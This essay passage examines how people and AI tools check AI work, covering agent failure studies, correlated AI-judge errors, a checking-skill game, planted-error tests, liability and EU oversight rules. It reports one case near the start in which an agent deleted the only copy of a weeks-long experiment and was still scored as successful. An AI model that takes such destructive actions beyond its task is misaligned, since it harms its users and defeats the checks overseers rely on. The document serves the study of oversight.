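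Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. After its first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Checking the final result would not have caught every failure. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

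A person would have to read the whole run to find such a step, so Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models to do it. The best model found the first mistake in 27% of programming runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Newer models may do better, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), based on more than 3,100 runs, argues that better models alone are unlikely to fix failures on long tasks.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes, and it did so more accurately than the six larger models. When it chose the best of an agent's several attempts, the agent's success rate on one test rose from 82% to 90%. This is good evidence that automated checking can improve quickly. But the model learned from runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, so its training still depended on people with the skill to find it.

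### Can AI check AI?

Automated review is already cheap enough to be worth buying even if it isn't very good. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. A review cost about 9 cents on average with the largest model and less than half a cent with the smallest.

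Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all settings, the models also rejected about 9% of the correct ones. The strict standard may exaggerate the failures, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the test may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. A majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good judges would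 all be marked wrong on the same items.

Other studies also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors between two kinds of AI judge, which persist with each vendor's more advanced version. These studies mostly compare models answering or judging the same items, rather than one model reviewing another's work. Still, a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it.

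In contrast, Litvak (2026) found in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that different systems often catch different errors. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Pooling results this way counts an error as caught if any one system flags it, while a majority vote requires most of them to agree. Pooling also produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure and which someone has to sort out.

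### Cheaper checking or automated checking?

AI-assisted checking reduces the effort a person needs to find an error, whereas automated checking replaces the person. The two can have opposite effects on the demand for checking skill.

Suppose that in the game, with an AI error rate of 10%, better tools cut the cost of a human check from 2 to slightly below 1. Supervision with an untrained checker would then cost a firm less than 5, making it cheaper than unsupervised deployment. Every firm would supervise regardless of the workforce's skill, so every worker would have a reason to train and the low-skill outcome would disappear.

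Suppose an almost free automated check catches 55% of the AI's errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 4.5%, and firms stop paying for human checks even if every worker has trained. If each remaining error costs 50, society is still better off. But automated checks may catch the errors that cost little and miss the ones that cost a lot. If each remaining error costs 100, human checks by trained workers are still worthwhile for society, but firms will supervise only if more than about 92% of workers have trained, up from two thirds before the automated check.

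*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives a successful example of making checking easier. People handled only the cases where the AI's confidence was low, and an assistant gave them evidence without revealing its own judgement. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when people had no assistant. The method depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable sign of its accuracy, and results from Rabanser and colleagues cast doubt on that for long tasks.

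Tools meant to help people check AI work can end up doing the checking for them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of published papers. The AI found problems in raw code that one expert thought no human reviewer would have looked for. But another expert repeatedly used an AI programming tool to confirm the AI reviewer's claims. A firm that buys tools to help its checkers would need to monitor whether the checkers still examine the evidence themselves.

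### When could public support end?

In the low-skill outcome, trained workers earn no premium, so a training subsidy has to exceed the full cost of training, 0.75 per task. Once more than two thirds of workers have trained, firms gain by supervising, and the subsidy can end. Waiting until more than half of firms already supervise would be safer, because until then new workers have no reason to train without the subsidy.

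Such a subsidy costs money early and may fail. If only new entrants train and a thirtieth of the workforce retires each year, it takes 20 years to train two thirds of the workforce. Until then, firms don't use the skill, so society pays for training and still bears all the AI's errors. If the government stops when 60% have trained, firms never start to supervise and the money is lost. Losses during the transition could offset much of the long-run gain, as in Cai's planner results. Training people in mid-career would be faster, but they would have less time left to use the skill.

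Subsidising supervision might work better. In the low-skill outcome, a firm needs a subsidy of just over 1 per task to supervise with untrained checkers. Once most firms supervise, workers have a reason to train, and the subsidy firms need falls to zero as the trained share approaches two thirds. Checkers also get practice from the start. However, firms could collect the subsidy for checkers who approve everything.

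An outside checking firm might avoid the need for a subsidy. Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* reports that an analyst at the research company IDC proposed services that independently verify AI decisions. In the game, such a service could train and employ a checker for 2.75 per task, and a client would save money at any price below 4. The client would no longer have to guess whether it will meet a trained worker, but it would need a way to judge the quality of the service's checks.

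Temporary support works only while the AI makes enough errors. If the error rate falls below 8.75%, firms stop supervising when support ends, even if every worker has trained:

| AI error rate | Permanent subsidy to firms, per task | Effect on society of continued supervision, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, once skill has recovered | Saves 1.25 |
| 8% | Just over 0.3 | Saves 0.45 |
| 5% | Just over 1.5 | Loses 0.75 |

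The last column excludes the subsidy because it is a transfer. It also excludes any cost of raising the taxes to pay for it. Permanent support is worthwhile at 8%, but at 5% the government should abandon it unless it expects errors to become more common or more expensive again.

In that case, keeping a reserve of trained people could be cheaper than supporting the whole workforce. At an error rate of 15%, firms supervise once more than a sixth of workers are trained. Keeping that many trained while the AI is reliable would cost about 0.125 per task. If the error rate then returned to 15%, the reserve would allow firms to resume supervision, which would eventually save 3.25 per task. The actual cost would be higher because people in the reserve would have to keep practising.

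### Scheduled practice without AI

The simplest way to keep people in practice is to have them do some of the work themselves. The World Economic Forum proposes making this an institutional requirement, and *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) suggests alternating between work with and without AI. Neither source reports a trial of its proposal. The idea is older than language models. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes *adaptive automation*, which periodically returns small manual tasks to operators. Engineers introduced it because operators' performance declined quickly when they only watched for failures.

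Park and colleagues simulated mandatory practice in their model, with an AI at 90% of the best human level. Average human capability rose from 0.16 without required practice to 0.22 with one day in ten, 0.31 with one day in five and 0.53, about half of full capability, with two days in five. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including that people learn nothing from the work they delegate. A real profession could need much less practice.

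Practicing one day a week without AI reduces a worker's total output by about 5% if AI raises her output by 30%, and by 10% if AI doubles it. Practice on old cases with known answers gives better feedback but produces nothing, so a day a week of it reduces her output by 20%. The experience of airline pilots suggests that the practice must also use the skill that checking requires.

Gan and Gan propose a study that could show whether practice is worth this cost. Teams would receive an AI checking tool in random order, and researchers would plant errors to measure how well people check without it. Separately, randomly chosen teams would get training to replace the lost practice. If skill held up without that training, firms could save the money.

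### Tests with planted errors

Airports already test their security staff with planted threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners otherwise almost never see a threat, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The software also gives screeners feedback and lets their employer measure their performance.

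Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students searching for a T among Ls. The T appeared on one screen in ten. When the researchers mixed 50 extra screens with a known T into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and feedback alone did not explain it.

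In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and planting one did little to help them find the other. This is a problem for AI review because whoever plants the errors has to know what the AI's real errors look like. Firms could plant mistakes that had previously reached their customers, but new models may make different ones. Nobody has shown that results from letter searches apply to reviewing contracts or code.

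The extra screens increased the students' work by a fifth. In the checking game, planting one error for every ten real tasks would add 0.2 to the cost of checking each real task. The firm would also have to keep every planted error from reaching a customer.

### Pay for errors found

Planted errors would also make it easier to reward careful checking. In the earlier example, where the AI erred in 1% of tasks, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors needed a bonus of about 250 for every correct output. Paying her 250 only when she finds an error gives her the same incentive and costs the firm an average of 2 per task.

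But she would earn this bonus only about once in 125 tasks, and few people would accept such irregular pay. If the firm planted errors in a tenth of tasks, a bonus of about 23 would be enough, and she would earn it about once in 12 tasks.

No published trial seems to have tested this kind of pay for AI review, but rewards for finding security flaws suggest what could go wrong. Some software companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, and Cyprus Mail says at least one major platform for such rewards paused programmes after a surge of AI-assisted reports. Paying for claimed errors encourages people to claim too many, so the firm needs someone to check the claims. It could avoid that checking by paying only for errors it planted, but reviewers might then learn to recognise those and ignore the rest.

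### Answering before the AI does

A system can ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. This keeps people practising and may stop the AI's suggestion from influencing them. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), designs that interrupt automatic acceptance in this way often reduce overreliance on AI in single decisions. However, three such designs failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

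In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians who answered first did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute longer per case, though this could also be due to chance. The AI's supposedly independent opinion sometimes seemed to follow the clinician's answer, so a system designed to get two separate opinions has to hide the clinician's answer from the AI and the AI's answer from the clinician.

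Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a method that never shows people the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if the two disagree. They simulated this method by recombining more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

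When the AI was wrong, though, the method did about 12 points worse. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, while people who received advice usually stuck to their own first answer. Based on the averages Berger and colleagues report, the method loses its advantage if accepting a wrong AI answer does about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It also saves no labour, because the first person judges every case and 22% to 49% of cases need a second person.

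None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether answering first preserves their skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost access to it, and that they asked more often when help was cheaper. It suggests requiring a first attempt or giving partial hints, but did not test either. The school experiment with GPT Tutor provides more encouraging evidence about hints. Users may resist such measures, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

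### What can liability do?

Liability is more flexible than a rule that requires human review. A firm that has to pay for the harm its AI causes can choose the cheapest mix of human and automated checks, and can stop checking when errors no longer justify the cost. In the checking game, liability would make the high-skill outcome possible again where customers or outsiders had been bearing too much of the harm.

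Ordinary damages would not get an economy out of the low-skill outcome, because firms in the game already bear the full cost of their errors there and still don't supervise. Damages of more than 100 per error would make them supervise even with untrained checkers, and the courts could return to ordinary damages once enough workers had trained. Until then, however, a firm's expected cost would rise from 5 to about 10 per task, and some firms might give up useful AI.

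Liability also requires someone to notice the error and trace it to the firm, which is difficult when few people can recognise errors. A small firm may go bankrupt before it has paid for a very large error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a market for "Liability-as-a-Service", in which companies insure the results of AI systems. An insurer could require good checks as a condition of cover. If errors were rare, it would have few claims from which to set a price, so it might also need tests with planted errors.

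### What does EU law require of human overseers?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must help overseers understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

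The deadline for these high-risk duties has moved to December 2027, Cyprus Mail reports. The delay gives firms more time to train overseers, but existing reviewers could also get out of practice in the meantime. The duties generally don't apply to a company that reviews its own code or contracts.

Article 26 asks for competence, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and requires no practice without AI. A firm can therefore appoint an overseer who has the right job title and training certificate but misses most errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many. It recommends approving only the most serious cases one by one and monitoring the rest. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to show what the human contributes.

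In the checking game, requiring a reviewer by law does little unless a regulator can enforce real checks. Suppose a nominal reviewer costs 0.1 per task and catches nothing. A firm that hires one pays 5.1 per task, so it switches to real supervision only if more than 60% of workers have trained, compared with 67% without the law. If a regulator could enforce real checks, every firm would have to supervise. This would at first cost firms an extra 1 per task because their checkers would be untrained, but it would give workers a reason to train. At a 10% error rate, firms would keep supervising voluntarily once enough workers had trained.

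A regulator could make overseers more likely to really check AI systems by testing their ability to do so. The World Economic Forum proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and Gan and Gan note that rules for nuclear reactors already require practice and periodic tests. For AI, an overseer might have to catch a set share of planted errors each year. Such a requirement is untested, and someone would have to keep the errors realistic as AI systems change.
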